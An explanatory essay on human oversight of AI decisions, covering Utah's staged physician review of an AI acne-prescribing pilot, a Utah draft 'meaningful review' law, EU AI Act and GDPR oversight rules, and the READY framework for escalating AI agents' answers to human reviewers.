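
A pilot in the US state of Utah shows how audits can control a system without using its uncertainty. The company Nolla Health runs an AI system that prescribes acne creams to adults without an office visit. It chooses among preapproved treatments on the basis of photographs and structured clinical data, and it does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review, in a pilot that ends on 5 October 2027:

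- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes to the patient.
- For another stage of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

Whether a physician sees a prescription depends on the stage of the pilot and, later, on random sampling, not on the model's confidence. Confident errors are therefore as likely to be sampled as any others. Oversight is strictest at the start of the pilot and relaxes as evidence accumulates.

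That evidence will be limited. If physicians found no errors in the first stage, the upper limit on the error rate would still be about 3%, and 500 cases without an error would lower it to 0.6%. An error-free record is unlikely. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, which would allow up to 20 disagreements in 500 cases. Not every disagreement is an error. In the second stage, however, the patient already has the prescription when the physician objects. For an acne cream, a day's delay usually does little harm, and the physician can tell the patient to stop. The same schedule would be much riskier for a drug that can cause serious harm with the first dose.

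The state also limits the company's power to relax the review. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), all parties must sign any change to the company's proposal, which includes the safety protocol. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm that the system's outputs cause.

An older Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a plan that requires a physician to verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers randomly sample about 10%. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November 2026. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the programme because it believes renewals require a new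 clinical assessment. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument. A renewal can depend on overdue laboratory work, new side effects or a drug the patient has since started taking, so an auditor who sees only the information the AI had could approve the same mistake.

In November 2026, Utah published a draft law that would not count most of this checking as "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft defines the term as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking after the event, does not count. Neither does an arrangement in which the output takes effect unless a clinician stops it, although Baum and Laux think a well-prepared human "switch" of this kind can protect people better than a "gate".

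By this definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot includes meaningful review. The later stages would remain legal only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla already has. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft also excludes review by clinicians who have too many cases, or too little time or information, to assess each output properly. A hospital therefore couldn't satisfy the definition by showing every answer to an overworked doctor. The state has asked for comments and may change the text before the 2027 legislative session.

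### What European law requires

Two European Union laws are relevant to the choice of design. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit and many medical devices, but it does not yet apply. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Even after those dates, a system already on the market can generally stay there without meeting the new obligations until its design changes significantly.

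Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Except for some uses of biometric identification, the article does not require a person to approve each decision, so all three designs can be lawful.

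Each design would have to meet the oversight requirements in a different way. If the system displays its confidence, the provider has to make sure users can interpret the number, which is hard to argue if predictions shown with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time. If the system withholds advice, users have to understand that a missing score doesn't mean the patient is healthy. Selective automation fits the duty to let overseers stop the system, but it fits less easily with their power to override an output "in any particular situation", because nobody is looking at the individual cases it automates. Audits and a right to reopen cases let someone reverse a decision later, but it isn't yet clear whether regulators will consider that enough where the harm is hard to undo.

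Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects how a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. A supplier can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they read in an hour. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also relaxed the Act's separate rule on staff knowledge. According to its recitals, organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

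The second law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, and the amendment did not change it. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face stricter conditions.

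A lender that automates its confident refusals therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, and if it relies on contract or consent, it must by law let applicants have the decision reopened. In November 2025 the Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that companies could use it even where a person could have made the decision. Article 22 doesn't normally apply to cases that the system defers to a person, or to the other two designs, provided the person really decides.

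That condition matters for a confidence display. European data protection authorities hold that token human involvement is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank whose staff approve nearly everything the model recommends may therefore be making automated decisions under the law, even though an employee signs off on each one.

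### Abstention and escalation by AI agents

When an AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as database searches, "abstention" can mean two things. The agent can conclude that a question has no definite answer, or the system can send the agent's finished answer to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate decisions. Its framework, READY, estimates how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability.

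One study tested 16 agents on 750 questions about past patients, for example whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent searched the patient's record and answered "yes", "no", "indeterminate" because data was lacking, or "indeterminate" because the case was medically ambiguous. It also stated its confidence. For 150 of the questions, one of the two indeterminate answers was correct.

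The escalation rule in READY uses only the agent's confidence, whichever answer it gives. Suppose the record contains no measurement of the patient's kidney function before the scan. If the agent answers "lack of data" with 95% confidence, the case doesn't need escalating, because a clinician with the same record could add nothing. If it answers "no" with 55% confidence, someone should check. For a patient still in hospital, an organisation might add a separate rule that sends "lack of data" answers to someone who can order the missing test.

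If the system accepts a share c of the answers, a share a of those are right, and reviewers resolve a share h of the others correctly, the reliability of the whole system is:

c × a + (1 − c) × h

In the invented workload, this gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 91%. Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability, not just the average, reached the target.

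GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. An organisation that chose between them by accuracy alone could have almost 100 more answers to review per 1,000 cases.

No clinicians reviewed the escalated cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, so no threshold in the test could bring reliability above 90%. If reviewers resolved only 75% correctly, reliability would fall by 5.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 4.4 for Sonnet 5. The framework can calculate how accurate reviewers must be for an agent to qualify.

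A person can wait to review the finished answer here because the agents only read records. An agent that sends payments or deletes files may do damage before it finishes, so a person has to approve some steps along the way. People can get used to frequent approval requests, as they can to any other display. Approval requests also make the system harder to evaluate. Researchers can try many thresholds on one set of finished answers, but refusing a payment changes what the agent does next, so they have to run the agent again with a real or simulated reviewer.
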